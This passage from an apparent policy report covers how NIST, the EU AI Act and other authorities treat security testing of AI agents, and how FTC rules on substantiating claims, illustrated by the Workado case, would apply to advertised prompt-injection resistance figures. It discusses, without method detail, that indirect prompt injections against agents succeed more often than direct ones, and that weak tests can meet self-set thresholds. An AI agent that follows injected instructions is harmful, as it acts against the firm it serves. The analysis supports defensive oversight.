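In the US, the standards agency NIST was still gathering evidence at the start of 2026. In January its AI centre, CAISI, issued a request for information asking industry how to measure the security of agents and how to limit and monitor their access to the systems around them. In February NIST launched an initiative on standards for agents, and its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how to identify agents and control what they may do. NIST's work therefore covers both kinds of evidence, but its standards are generally voluntary for private companies.

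The Financial Stability Board consulted in 2026 on sound practices for financial institutions' use of AI. Its recommendations have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. AIUC's response to the consultation combined the two kinds of evidence, verified security guarantees and measured attack rates.

The EU's AI Act goes furthest in requiring tests by law, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires developers to test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also protect against inputs designed to make a model err, a description that fits prompt injection.

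Under the Act, the developer chooses the threshold. A developer could define a test with weak static attacks, set a threshold of 1% and pass. Whether that counts as appropriate will probably depend on technical standards and how strictly authorities check.

An agent that only pays invoices is probably not high-risk, since the Act's list of high-risk uses in finance covers assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. The duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

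| Authority | Enforced limits | Test results | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | Controls of the firm's choice; preset limits as an option for consumers | No required measure | Existing duties on regulated firms |
| Mills Review | Mandates with a scope, limits and a way to revoke them | Tests in live operation | Recommendations to the FCA |
| National Cyber Security Centre | Restrictions that do not depend on the model | No required measure | Advice |
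| NIST | Under study | Under study | Generally voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Security measures of the developer's choice | Tests against thresholds set in advance | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 |

### A published robustness figure as a claim

A US company can publish an attack success rate without a regulator's approval, but consumer protection law applies to the claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. If an advertisement refers to a particular level of proof, such as test results, the company must have at least that level of proof.

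The FTC applied this principle to an AI accuracy claim in its case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's April 2025 complaint, independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general text. The complaint also said that the developers had trained the underlying model mainly on academic writing, although Workado marketed the tool for a much wider range of text.

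Workado settled, and the FTC made the order final in August 2025. The company may not make claims about the effectiveness of such products unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must also keep that evidence and notify customers about the settlement.

The order binds only Workado, and a settlement is weaker precedent than a court judgment. Applying it to agents is an inference, but the situations are similar. Suppose a company advertises that its invoice agent "resists 99.95% of prompt injections", based on tests of direct attacks typed by a user. An invoice agent mainly faces indirect attacks, which succeeded far more often than direct ones against GPT-5.6 Sol. Like Workado's figure, the advertised figure would come from a test that does not match the product's use.

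By the same inference, a company that advertises robustness would need records of exactly how it ran the test, and would have to check whether the figure still held after a model update or a newly published attack. The phrase "provably secure" would also need support, and a theorem about a mathematical model of an agent would provide little if nobody had checked the advertised software against that model.

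The invoice firm should act without waiting for a regulator to test this reasoning. It can ask the vendor to put the figure in the contract, along with the test conditions and a duty to report any later result that contradicts it. If the vendor refuses, the firm should give the figure little weight when setting the agent's limits.
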